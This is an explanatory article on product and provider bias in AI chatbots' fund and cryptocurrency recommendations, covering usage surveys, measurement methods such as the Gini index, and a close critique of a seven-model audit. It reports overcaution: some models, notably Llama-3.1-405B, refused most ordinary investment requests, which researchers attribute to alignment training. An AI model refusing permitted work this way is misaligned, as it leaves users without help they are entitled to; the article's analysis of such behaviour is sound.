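# Product and provider bias in AI chatbots' cryptocurrency and mutual-fund recommendations

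## What product and provider bias are, and how a chatbot comes to name a fund or a coin

When people ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini where to invest, the chatbots often name a particular product, such as Bitcoin or a fund run by the American company Vanguard. Since early 2025, researchers have been testing whether the same few names come up no matter how the question changes.

In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent thousands of investment requests to seven large language models, the text-trained programs that chatbots run on. In a typical request, an imagined user has 10,000 US dollars to invest for less than one year and wants a mutual fund plan that names each fund and the amount to put into it. Requests for a cryptocurrency plan similarly give a sum of money, a number of years and a tolerance for risk. The models return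 only a list of names with an amount beside each. The usual fund names are Vanguard, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and most of the models favour Bitcoin and Ether among coins.

Zhi and colleagues' requests leave a model little choice but to name something, a set-up known as forced naming. Ordinary people ask more loosely. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected questions from about 1,000 US adults. One of them, aged 23 and earning 30,000 dollars a year, wanted "slow gain" in a "somewhat safe way" and mentioned no company. The researchers adjusted the age and income slightly for a simulation and sent the question to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model suggested an emergency fund first, then a Roth IRA (a US retirement account with tax-free withdrawals), and named Fidelity, Vanguard and Schwab in brackets. For the investment itself, it suggested a fund that tracks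 the whole stock market, or one that shifts toward safer assets as retirement approaches, without naming a brand.

### Funds and coins

A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy stocks, bonds or other securities, and each investor owns a share of the pool. The company that runs the fund is its fund manager. An index fund holds the securities in a published index, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, instead of picking among them, which makes it cheap to run. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange during the day, and many ETFs are index funds. Several managers sell funds that track the same index. Vanguard's and Fidelity's S&P 500 funds hold practically the same companies in the same proportions, so a chatbot that prefers one is choosing between sellers more than between investments.

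Bitcoin, launched in 2009 with no company or central bank behind it, was the first cryptocurrency, a form of digital money whose ownership records sit on a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a network that also runs programs and charges its users fees in ether. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The two best known are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. A stablecoin that works as intended never rises in price, so when a model names one to somebody looking for an investment, the advice is close to "stay in cash".

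### Product bias, provider bias and bias against groups of users

Product bias is a model's systematic tendency to recommend particular investment products across different requests. A single answer that names a Vanguard fund is not evidence of this bias, because the bias shows only if the model keeps recommending the same products when the budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and market conditions all vary.

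Provider bias is the same tendency toward one company's products. The term comes from *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of AI-written code. The study describes models that repeatedly used services from certain companies, such as Google's speech recognition, and sometimes replaced a service the user had chosen.

Product bias and provider bias can occur separately. A model that spreads its picks evenly over a dozen Vanguard funds has little product bias but a lot of provider bias. Zhi and colleagues grouped each company's funds together before counting, so their mutual-fund results, published as product bias, actually measure provider bias. Bitcoin has no issuer, so only product bias applies to it. Neither term implies that the recommended product is bad or that anyone intended the model to prefer it.

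Product and provider bias are different from bias against groups of users, which research on language models has studied for longer. A model is biased against a group if users who ask the same thing get different answers because of their gender, race or age. Choukhmane and colleagues also tested for this. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests, and GPT-5.2 recommended a smaller share of stocks to the women. A model that named the same Vanguard fund to everyone would pass that test and still have the strongest provider bias that could be measured. Zhi and colleagues left the investor's age and occupation out of their requests to keep the two kinds of bias separate.

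Britain's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a survey of 5,026 UK adults in April 2026 for its *AI Consumer Research*. In the survey, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend what benefits companies rather than them, and 42% were highly concerned about unfair treatment based on a person's background.

### How many people ask

Published estimates of how many people take money questions to AI range from 7% to 56%, and much of the difference comes from what the surveys counted. Walster and Waters's *The Early Adopters* reports a 2025 US survey that put the share using a generative AI chatbot for financial advice at 7%, up from 3% a year earlier. Lloyds Banking Group's 56% includes every UK adult who had used AI tools in the past year for budgeting, saving or looking up information about money, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025).

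Most 2026 surveys fall between those extremes. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports the results of a Gallup poll. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) separates reading about investments from making them. YouGov surveyed people who invest without a financial adviser. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* cites a figure from the market-research firm J.D. Power.

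| Survey | Whom it counted | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp (Gallup), spring 2026 | US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year | Sought guidance from AI tools | 18% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Any use for finances or investing | 25% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | The same adults | Researched investment options | 11% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | The same adults | Made a specific investment because of AI | 5% |
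| YouGov, June 2026 | 854 US investors without a current adviser | Learn about investment products or strategies | 14% |
| FCA, April 2026 | 5,026 UK adults with a bank account | Currently use AI for a personal finance task | 16% |
| WNYC (J.D. Power), August 2026 | 4,000 people in the US | Turned to AI in the past three months to help manage finances | 40% |

Gallup's 18% is a share of the three-quarters of adults who had sought guidance from anyone, so it amounts to 13 or 14% of all adults. The headline of Morga (2026), *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, incorrectly presents it as a fifth of the whole country.

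The more popular claim that half of Americans ask AI for financial advice has a similar problem. It appears in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), a press release on work by Choukhmane and colleagues, who cite J.D. Power for the US figure. J.D. Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* does give 51% as a share of consumers, but the slides in its *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025) suggest a narrower base. Among people under 40, the slides show 61% using AI tools at all and 62% having used one for financial advice. The second share cannot exceed the first if both describe the same people, so J.D. Power presumably put the advice question only to AI users. The 51% would then be a share of AI users, and since 51% of all consumers used AI, about 26% of all consumers would have asked it for financial advice.

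That happens to match the figure in El Issa's *Data*, an article on a survey by the personal-finance site NerdWallet. J.D. Power's *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice* reports that when the company asked people two months after the 51% result where they typically go for financial advice, only 14% included AI.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. For half the country to be asking chatbots about money, almost every chatbot user would have to do it. The newer high figures, WNYC's 40% and the 53% of bank and card customers in the ABA Banking Journal (2026), are hard to reconcile with this unless some respondents counted other kinds of AI, such as search engine summaries.

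AI use is much more common among people who are choosing an investment, and the products a chatbot tends to name matter most for them. The FCA found that about a third of UK adults who had shopped for investments in the past year used AI to help, though most compared its advice with other sources. In July 2026 the regulator polled 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Four in five of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, and 38% of the whole group thought it was fine to invest based on AI output alone.

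### How a name gets into an answer

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Suppose an answer has reached the words "a low-cost index fund from", and the model gives Vanguard a 40% probability and Fidelity 30%, while other providers share the rest (the numbers are invented). If the software always picks the most likely piece, it will name Vanguard every time, even though the model gave Vanguard only a 40% probability.

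A model first learns by predicting the next word in enormous collections of web pages, books and articles, so names that often appear near words like "retirement" or "index fund" become likely continuations. News reports, forum posts and marketing copy can all contribute to these associations.

Developers next use alignment training, which adjusts the model with example answers and ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions, adds warnings and declines some requests. This training could make the model more likely to name a familiar, cautious-sounding product, or make it avoid products altogether. In tests by Zhi and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B refused 51,487 of 81,000 requests, while DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused one. The researchers suspect that alignment training taught some models to treat investing as too risky a subject. Because a refusal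 names no product, alignment training also affects which requests produce recommendations that can be counted.

A chatbot usually receives hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. The company that runs the service writes them and could use them to favour a brand or forbid brand names. Researchers who use a model through its programming interface supply their own instructions, so their results may differ from the public app's. Zhi and colleagues, for example, wrote a system prompt that demanded names and amounts with no explanation. This ruled out answers like "any cheap index fund will do", which many advisers would consider good.

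Many chatbots also search the web before they answer and feed passages from the pages into the model. They can then name a product that was rare or absent in the training text, such as a fund launched last month, and the names they give depend heavily on which sites the search returns. Some of those sites have commercial interests. NerdWallet, for example, discloses alongside El Issa's article that payments from partners may affect which products it highlights. A chatbot that draws on such a site could pass on a paid preference even if its developer received no payment.

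The last influence is the user's wording. Fewer than 3% of the people in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey named a specific fund or stock by its ticker symbol, so most of this influence is less direct. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that men more often used words like "portfolio", "strategy" and "crypto", and got more aggressive advice. Asking which coin to buy steers the chatbot even more, because the question almost rules out the answer "none".

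Researchers have offered three explanations for why chatbots favour certain names. The first is that models repeat the companies mentioned most in their training data. Zhi and colleagues lean toward this explanation and point to the heavy media coverage of famous firms, but they did not test it. The second is that alignment choices meant to make models cautious or helpful favour some products as a side effect. The third is commercial arrangements, from advertising in chatbots to less public deals. Zhi and colleagues suggest that chatbots may adopt paid placement, as search engines did, and *The Invisible Hand* warns similarly about sponsors. Tim de Silva, a Stanford economist and one of Choukhmane's co-authors, told Blumberg that developers know how many people use their models for financial advice, and that "there may be an incentive to get people to buy certain products".

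The explanations lead to different predictions. If training text is the cause, a product's share of recommendations should rise with the amount and tone of its coverage, and the bias should exist before alignment training. If alignment training is the cause, the model's recommendations should differ before and after it. If the cause is commercial, the model should favour companies with ties to its developer, and this bias should be weaker or absent in rivals' models. More than one explanation could be true, since a paid instruction would act on a model whose recommendations were already biased.

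## How the bias is measured

Two measures of how strongly a model favours a product are investment-amount share and recommendation frequency. Investment-amount share is the fraction of all money allocated in the model's answers that goes to the product. It estimates where savings would flow if every user followed the advice. Recommendation frequency is the product's share of all product mentions, which estimates how often users come across its name. Researchers often add the Gini index, which measures how unevenly a model spreads its recommendations.

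### Shares of money and shares of mentions

Suppose three people ask a chatbot for a cryptocurrency plan and get the answers below. The amounts are invented, and Solana is the coin of a network that competes with Ethereum.

| | Bitcoin | Ether | Solana | USDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | $7,000 | $3,000 | not named | not named |
| Second answer | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | not named |
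| Third answer | not named | $0 | not named | $40,000 |
| Investment-amount share | 40% | 20% | 7% | 33% |
| Recommendation frequency | 29% | 43% | 14% | 14% |

Three of the seven mentions in the answers are of Ether, so its recommendation frequency is 3/7, or 43%. The measure of allocation converts the money in each answer to proportions, then averages them across the answers. Bitcoin gets 70% of the money in the first answer, 50% in the second and none in the third, so its average is 40%.

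Zhi and colleagues also convert amounts into proportions, so that requests with large budgets carry no more weight than those with small ones. Their imagined users have between 10,000 and 50,000 dollars. Adding up dollars instead would make one answer to the richest user count as much as five answers to the poorest. In the invented example, it would raise USDC's share from 33% to 67% only because the third person had more to invest.

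When a request mentions no budget, the model returns a ranked list without amounts. Zhi and colleagues divide the investment according to rank, presumably with more for the higher places, but they do not state the weights. In a list of three, weights of 3, 2 and 1 would give the top product 50%, while weights that halve at every step would give it 57%. In a list of ten, the same two rules would give it 18% and 50%. This uncertainty affects only one in six requests about funds and coins, but it affects every request about savings accounts, because those all asked for ranked lists.

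The researchers also had to standardise names before counting them, since a model may write either "BTC" or "Bitcoin". They matched coin aliases automatically against data from the Binance exchange. Two of them manually grouped mutual funds by management company, because they only wanted to know whether models favour the big companies. A plan with 4,000 dollars in Vanguard's S&P 500 fund and 6,000 in its bond fund therefore counts as 10,000 dollars for Vanguard. The combined figure doesn't show whether the model chose a cheap index fund or an expensive specialised one.

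### Why the two measures disagree

In the invented example, Ether is mentioned most often but Bitcoin receives the most money, partly because the third answer names Ether and gives it nothing. Real models show the same kind of mismatch. In its stock plans, Gemini-1.5-Flash put the most money into VOO, a Vanguard fund that tracks the S&P 500, but named Microsoft most often. Zhi and colleagues looked into such mismatches and found answers that recommended a product but assigned it zero dollars.

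The researchers suggest that the model had often encountered the product's name in investing text that called it risky, so it named the product but allocated no money to it. They did not test this or report how often the model recommended zero dollars. Unequal amounts could produce the same mismatch without any zeros, for example if a model named VOO in fewer answers but gave it most of the budget each time. A user would probably read a zero-dollar recommendation more as a warning than as advice, but recommendation frequency counts it as a full mention.

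Recommendation frequency also has a ceiling. If each answer names a product at most once, a product's largest possible share of the mentions falls as the model names more products per answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo names 2.29 stocks per answer on average, so a stock that appeared in every answer would have only about 44% of the mentions (1/2.29).

Multiplying a product's share of mentions by the average number of products per answer gives the share of answers that include the product. Microsoft accounts for 23.34% of GPT-4o's stock mentions, and GPT-4o names an average of 3.54 stocks per answer, so about 83% of its answers include Microsoft.

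The correction can reverse a comparison between models. Ether makes up 18.46% of Gemini-1.5-Flash's coin mentions and only 7.50% of Llama-3.1-405B's, but Gemini names an average of 1.13 coins per answer and Llama names 4.72. Ether therefore appears in about 21% of Gemini's answers and 35% of Llama's.

Gemini-1.5-Flash names an average of 2.72 funds per answer, so a fund named once in every answer would receive 37% of mentions. When researchers merge funds by manager, a manager can exceed that share because one answer can name several of its funds. Vanguard has about 90% of mentions, so Zhi and colleagues must have counted each of its funds separately. A manager's share of mentions therefore cannot be converted into the share of answers that name it.

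### The Gini index

The Gini index comes from research on income inequality. Let n be the number of products and x_i the number of mentions of product i, with the products sorted from least to most recommended. The index is then

GI = Σ (2i − n − 1) x_i ÷ (n Σ x_i)

where both sums run from i = 1 to n. Researchers can also use amounts of money for x_i.

The term in brackets is a weight, negative for the least recommended products and positive for the most recommended. If all products have the same number of mentions, the weighted counts cancel out and the index is 0. In the invented example, Solana and USDC have one mention each, Bitcoin has two and Ether has three. Their weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the numerator is −3 − 1 + 2 + 9 = 7. Dividing by 4 × 7 gives 0.25. If one of the n products gets all the mentions, the index is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

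Zhi and colleagues give the formula without mentioning the sorting, but the sorting is essential because the same four counts in reverse order produce −0.25. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023), a critical review of measures for systems that recommend things like films or products, states the order.

The index depends heavily on products that are rarely named. If a model names four products 100 times each, the index is 0. If it also names 96 other products once each, there are 100 products and 496 mentions. The 96 rare products contribute −384 to the numerator and the four favourites contribute 38,400, so the index is 38,016 ÷ 49,600, or about 0.77. This score suggests severe bias, even though the recommendations have become more varied and each favourite's share of mentions has fallen from 25% to about 20%.

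Zhi and colleagues define n as the number of distinct products that appear in the responses, which lowers the index by excluding products the model never names. If a model recommended only Vanguard, n would be 1 and the index would be 0, the score for perfect equality. Including nine competitors with zero recommendations each would raise the index to 0.9.

This distorts comparisons between real models. Vanguard gets about 90% of Gemini-1.5-Flash's fund recommendations and about 40% of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's. Yet Claude scores as more biased on the Gini index for investment amounts, at 0.96 against Gemini's 0.90. Gemini's index could not exceed 0.92 because it named only 12 managers, whereas Claude named 100.

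Rampisela and colleagues include items that a system never recommends in the index. Even then, the index can reach 1 only if a single item fills every slot. If each answer must list k different products out of n, the maximum is 1 − k/n, so a model that names three different coins out of 20 in each answer cannot score above 0.85. The researchers propose rescaling the index so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores the system could reach. This works well for a film service with a fixed catalogue, but for investments somebody must first decide which coins or fund managers belong in the catalogue.

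Repeating a question more times tends to turn up more names that a model rarely gives. In *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, Żatuchin (2026) put 50 buying questions, on topics such as business software and telemedicine apps, to six recent models 15 times each. For the five models without web search, 43 to 46 of the 50 questions produced at least one organisation that appeared in only one of the 15 answers. An investment audit that repeats its requests more often would probably collect more such names and report a higher Gini index for the same model.

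The number of organisations counted also depends on how names are recognised. When Żatuchin restored rare names that a filter had removed, the median number of organisations per question for Mistral Large rose from 31 to 38. Judging every candidate name again raised it to 40.5. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, whose commercial product uses this kind of repeated testing.

The Gini index also doesn't show which product a model favours. A model that favours Bitcoin gets the same score as one that favours an obscure coin equally strongly. *The Invisible Hand* reports an average index of 0.91 for speech-recognition code, but only the accompanying share shows that Google benefits, with more than 78% of the programs using its service.

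For comparing overall concentration, it matters little whether researchers use money or mentions, since Zhi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the two versions of the index. However, the labels on their two fund tables are probably swapped. For GPT-4o, the shares labelled as recommendation frequency give an index of 0.91, which they report for investment amount, and the shares labelled as investment amount give 0.88, which they report for frequency. The same mismatch occurs for Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3. They also describe Vanguard's 92.80% in Gemini-1.5-Flash as a share of money in the text but label it as a share of mentions in the table.

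None of these measures shows that a model is at fault, because that judgment depends on which distribution of recommendations a study treats as unbiased. If Vanguard gets half of a model's fund recommendations, that could be too much, too little or about right. The Gini index uses equal recommendations for every product counted as its baseline. By that standard, a new memecoin should be recommended as often as Bitcoin. Rampisela and colleagues contrast equal exposure with a different idea of fairness, in which an item's chance of exposure depends on how relevant it is to users. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that no universal definition of fairness exists.

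### What a sound audit reports

To make sense of such figures, a reader needs to know how many requests the model refused, how many times the researchers repeated each request, and how they worded it. The report should also state whether web search was on, which version of the model answered, and when.

Official guidance on testing language models is still new. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, remarking that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests of what models can do but not tests of how they tend to behave, which would include product bias. Much of its advice is still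 useful here.

Shares are calculated after refusals are removed, so they can overstate how often users receive a recommendation. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests and recommends Bitcoin in 90 of the other 100. Bitcoin appears in 90% of the answers, but only 9% of requests led to that recommendation. Zhi and colleagues removed refusals and other unusable answers, which left 475,438 of 551,250 responses about single types of investment. They detected refusals by searching for words such as "cannot" and "sorry", which can miss refusals phrased differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends also reading answers by hand to catch subtle refusals.

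A model can also answer the same request differently each time, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Zhi and colleagues asked each question five times. Whether that is enough depends on what the researchers want to compare. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find out how many repeats are needed. Let B be the variance between questions in the number of brands named, and W the variance between repeats of the same question. The reliability of an average over r repeats is B ÷ (B + W/r), where 1 would mean that chance plays no part. Reliability reaches 0.8, a common target, when r = 4W/B, so a study needs 12 repeats if W is three times B.

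One or two repeats were enough for 250 different questions, but for five versions of a single question about gifts, five repeats gave a reliability of only 0.27, with a wide margin of error. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats, but Żatuchin withdrew the recommendation because it was based on synthetic data.

Repeating one wording many times doesn't show how a model responds to other wordings. Zhi and colleagues inserted each user's circumstances into fixed sentences and told the model each time that it was "a recommender system that helps users with investment planning", so the recommendation shares they measured may not hold for people who ask in their own words. In a sound audit, researchers therefore try several phrasings and publish their exact requests, including any system prompt.

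The effect of web search is hard to isolate. One of the six models in Żatuchin's test, Perplexity's Sonar, searched the web. It named a median of 8 organisations per question over 15 runs, while the others named between 15 and 31. Search may have narrowed the choice, but Sonar is also a different model, and its answers were much shorter than some of the other models' answers, typically about 1,300 characters compared with 8,300 for Mistral Large. Running the same model with search on and off would give a clearer result.

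A familiar name such as ChatGPT can refer to different models over time. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* raises this problem for health advice. CHART, a reporting checklist for research on medical chatbots, covers model identifiers, prompts and the archiving of answers. Zhi and colleagues give a fixed version for some models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they used the label "latest", which can later point to a newer version.

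The researchers also accessed Llama and DeepSeek through another company's cloud service. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different services, so an audit should name the service too. Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently if the company changes the software around it. Żatuchin therefore recommends comparing answers from separate periods before treating them as one set.

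## An audit of seven models: which fund managers and coins they name

Zhi and colleagues published the first large audit of product bias in March 2025. They sent 16,200 investment requests to seven models, five times each, and collected 567,000 answers. Vanguard came first among fund managers in all seven models. All seven named Ether more often than any other coin, but four put the most money into Bitcoin.

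The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3. All date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo in the audit, so an exact repeat is probably no longer possible.

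### How the researchers built the requests

Each request combines ready-made sentences about an investor's situation. The researchers chose a few options for each detail.

| Detail | Options |
|---|---|
| Budget | 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000 US dollars |
| Term | Less than one year, one to three years, three to ten years, more than ten years |
| Risk tolerance | Risk-averse, risk-neutral |
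| Market conditions | Expansion, crisis, recession, recovery |
| Category, for funds | Nine styles that combine company size with how cheap the shares are |
| Category, for coins | Payments, POW, Layer 1/Layer 2, Seed, Meme, DeFi, Launchpool, Infrastructure, BNB Chain, Solana |

A request can leave out any of these details. If "left out" counts as an option for each, budget, term, risk and market conditions have 6 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 450 combinations. A separate test, in which the models divided money between types of investment, also had 450 requests. For coins, each combination comes with one of the ten categories or with none, so 10 in 11 coin requests (91%) name a category.

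Because the instructions forced the models to name products without any explanation, the audit cannot show how often they would have volunteered a name.

None of the imagined investors likes risk. This matters most for cryptocurrency, where two-thirds of the requests are for a plan for a user described as averse or neutral to risk.

### Fund managers

The table uses Zhi and colleagues' labels and lists, for each model, Vanguard's two shares followed by the same two shares for the second-place manager.

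| Model | Vanguard, investment-amount share | Vanguard, recommendation frequency | Second place (amount, frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.20% | 54.70% | Fidelity (34.95%, 30.60%) |
| GPT-4o | 58.62% | 70.23% | Fidelity (18.42%, 15.26%) |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 89.57% | 92.80% | Schwab (7.44%, 5.58%) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 36.50% | 44.45% | T. Rowe Price (20.20%, 18.80%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 24.43% | 40.30% | Fidelity (21.30%, 22.74%) |
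| Qwen-Plus | 42.71% | 66.09% | Fidelity (24.61%, 18.17%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.97% | 52.79% | Fidelity (18.06%, 14.15%) |

The size of Vanguard's lead varies widely. Gemini gives Vanguard almost all of the money, while GPT-3.5-Turbo splits most of it between Vanguard and Fidelity. Llama gives Vanguard, Fidelity, BlackRock and T. Rowe Price between 17% and 24% each. Still, the same few companies fill the top places in every model's answers, and even Llama gives those four managers 82% of the money.

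Vanguard also appeared in answers to requests for stocks. Its VOO fund received 15.51% of the money Gemini allocated to stocks, the largest share, and 9.21% of DeepSeek-V3's, behind only Apple and Microsoft.

Llama's fund figures are less reliable than the other models' because it refused 23,917 fund requests. The researchers' printed list of nine styles includes one style twice, and their totals suggest that they also asked about it twice. If so, each model received about 24,750 fund requests, and Llama's shares are based on roughly 800 answers, about 3% of its requests.

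#### Which figure is the money?

The paper's text gives 92.80% as the share of money Gemini allocates to Vanguard, but its tables list 92.80% as the recommendation frequency and 89.57% as the share of money.

The two fund tables probably have their labels swapped, so the text may well be right. The Gini indexes of three other models suggest a swap, and Gemini's fit one too. Gemini's index is 0.90 for the column labelled as frequency and 0.89 for the column labelled as money, while Zhi and colleagues report 0.90 for money and 0.89 for frequency.

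Vanguard leads whichever way the labels are read, but the mix-up affects how a model appears to favour it. With the labels as printed, Qwen-Plus gives Vanguard 66% of its mentions but only 43% of the money, so it would be naming Vanguard funds often and putting relatively small sums into them. If the labels are exchanged, Vanguard gets 43% of the mentions and 66% of the money, so it gets more money per mention than its rivals. Zhi and colleagues write that the two distributions "align fairly well" for funds, but a gap of 23 percentage points is hard to describe that way.

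#### What the style requests do

In a typical fund request in the audit, the user says they tend to invest in funds that buy, for example, small companies with a high book-to-market ratio. This ratio compares a company's value in its accounts with its stock market price, and a high ratio means the shares are cheap relative to what the company owns. The researchers took the idea from Fama and French, two economists who used company size and book-to-market ratios to explain why some shares earn more than others. Most people who ask a chatbot about funds probably don't mention this ratio.

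A user who wants small, cheap companies needs something more specialised than an ordinary index fund. An S&P 500 fund, for example, holds only large companies, both cheap and expensive. Such requests may have led the models to name some managers they would otherwise rarely mention. Dimensional Fund Advisors, known for funds of small and cheap stocks, has 8.02% of the money DeepSeek allocated and 9.63% of its mentions, as the figures are labelled. Royce, a small-company specialist, is in the top ten for both DeepSeek and Claude.

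Requests without a style make up only about 9% of the total, so they cannot account for Vanguard's lead by themselves. Even if Vanguard had received all the money in those requests, most of its share in each model would still come from requests for particular styles. Vanguard sells funds for many of these styles. The published shares combine all the styles, so they don't show how a model would answer if simply asked which fund to buy.

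### Coins

Bitcoin and Ether lead in most models, but by less than Vanguard leads among fund managers.

| Model | Bitcoin, money | Ether, money | Bitcoin, mentions | Ether, mentions | Most money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.97% | 23.26% | 24.88% | 25.42% | Bitcoin |
| GPT-4o | 21.34% | 25.03% | 18.21% | 23.57% | Ether |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 20.53% | 19.18% | 17.43% | 18.46% | USDC (31.36%) |
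| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 35.23% | 26.41% | 18.25% | 19.75% | Bitcoin |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.03% | 8.13% | 5.16% | 7.50% | BNB (11.58%) |
| Qwen-Plus | 39.01% | 22.63% | 22.32% | 22.85% | Bitcoin |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.55% | 22.02% | 17.51% | 18.97% | Bitcoin |

Claude and Qwen-Plus each put about 62% of the money into the two coins together. Llama put only 15% into them and spread the rest widely, with 36% going to coins outside its top ten. Its first choice was BNB, the coin of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

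Ether's lead over Bitcoin in mentions is small. It is about half a percentage point in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen-Plus, and exceeds three points only in GPT-4o. The request categories may explain the lead, since Ether suits some requests that Bitcoin doesn't, such as those about decentralised finance (DeFi). DeFi means lending and trading through programs on a shared ledger, and much of it runs on Ethereum.

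#### Gemini's stablecoin

Gemini's preference for USDC looks sensible for some of the imagined investors, since somebody who dislikes risk and needs the money back within a year is probably better off with a stablecoin than with Bitcoin. Gemini put about 37% of its coin money into dollar stablecoins, with smaller amounts in USDT and BUSD than in USDC.

The 31.36% for USDC is nevertheless hard to reconcile with Gemini's other figures. USDC has 14.39% of Gemini's mentions, and Gemini names an average of 1.13 coins per answer, so about 16% of its answers include USDC. If every answer invests the whole sum and counts equally, USDC can receive at most about 16% of the money.

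Zhi and colleagues found answers that named a product and gave it zero dollars. The figures would fit if around half of Gemini's coin answers invested nothing. The 31.36% would then describe only the answers that invested something. Gemini also refused more than four in ten coin requests, so its shares of money might be based on fewer than a third of the requests. An error in one of the published averages would be a simpler explanation.

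BUSD is also a strange choice, because its issuer, Paxos, stopped creating new coins on 21 February 2023, although it still redeems existing ones for dollars, according to its *BUSD Announcement*. In answers collected well after that date, Llama put 4.71% of the money into BUSD and Gemini put in 2.77%. The models were presumably trained on text written while people still widely used the coin.

#### How much the categories push the answer

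The researchers took the ten coin categories from Binance, choosing those with the most daily trading. Two of them almost specify a coin. A user who says "I tend to invest in solana" has nearly chosen SOL, the Solana network's own coin, and the same is true of BNB Chain and BNB.

Each category appears in one of every eleven coin requests. A model that put all the money into SOL whenever the request mentioned Solana, and never named SOL otherwise, would give SOL 9% of the money. SOL's actual share is between 7.8% and 8.9% in five of the seven models, 11.7% in DeepSeek and 4.6% in Llama. The models probably did not behave exactly this way, but SOL's place near the top is still weak evidence of a preference for it. The same is true of BNB, whose share ranges from 3.7% to 11.6%.

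The pressure is even clearer in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The ten coins it put the most money into include one listed as "POW", with 1.46%. POW is also one of the categories, short for proof of work, the method Bitcoin's computers use to agree on the ledger. The model seems to have repeated the category name as though it were a coin.

Other categories require knowledge that few users have. Binance's *Seed Tag* describes "Seed" coins as usually being at an early stage and possibly having no working product yet. According to Binance's *Introducing Seed Tags & Monitoring Tags for Tokens with High Volatility* (2023), the exchange introduced the label in July 2023 and began requiring anyone who wanted to trade such coins to take a quiz every 90 days. The audit uses the word without explaining it. Because the researchers combined every category with all levels of risk tolerance, some requests come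 from a risk-averse investor who tends to invest in "Seed". A model has no good answer to such a request, so the coin it names reveals little about its preferences.

The categories named in the requests favor other coins more often than Bitcoin. Bitcoin plausibly fits three of them: payments, proof of work and Layer 1/Layer 2 (base networks and the networks built on top of them). Requests for these three categories and requests that name no category together make up four of every eleven, or 36%. In the rest, the user asks for something else, such as meme coins, which attract buyers mainly through jokes and online popularity.

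Claude recommended Bitcoin far more often than that. It named an average of 3.42 coins per answer, and 18.25% of those mentions were Bitcoin, so about 62% of its answers included Bitcoin if none named it twice. Even if Claude named Bitcoin every time it fitted the request, it must also have named it in about four in ten of the requests for other kinds of coin. This is better evidence of product bias than the share of money, because Claude often named Bitcoin when the request was for something else. By the same calculation, GPT-4o named Bitcoin in only 25% of its answers and may have followed the categories more closely.

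If no request had specified a category, the shares of Bitcoin and Ether would probably be higher, and those of SOL, BNB and the meme coins lower. One in eleven requests did leave the category out, so the data could be used to check this, but the published coin tables combine those requests with the rest.

When Zhi and colleagues asked the models to divide money between stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts, all seven gave cryptocurrencies the smallest share. Qwen-Plus put 65.22% into mutual funds, GPT-4o favoured savings accounts and GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured stocks. The coin results therefore apply to users who have already decided to buy cryptocurrency, and do not suggest that these models promote it over other investments.

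### How concentrated the answers are, and how alike

Across the seven models, the average Gini index of recommendation frequency is 0.91 for both funds and coins, 0.94 for stocks and 0.93 for savings accounts. The overall average is 0.92. Zhi and colleagues describe such values as exceptionally high.

The index is higher for savings accounts than for funds, even though the leading bank receives less than 10% of the money in six of the seven models, while Vanguard receives at least 24% in every model. The hundreds of banks that the models rarely named probably explain the higher index.

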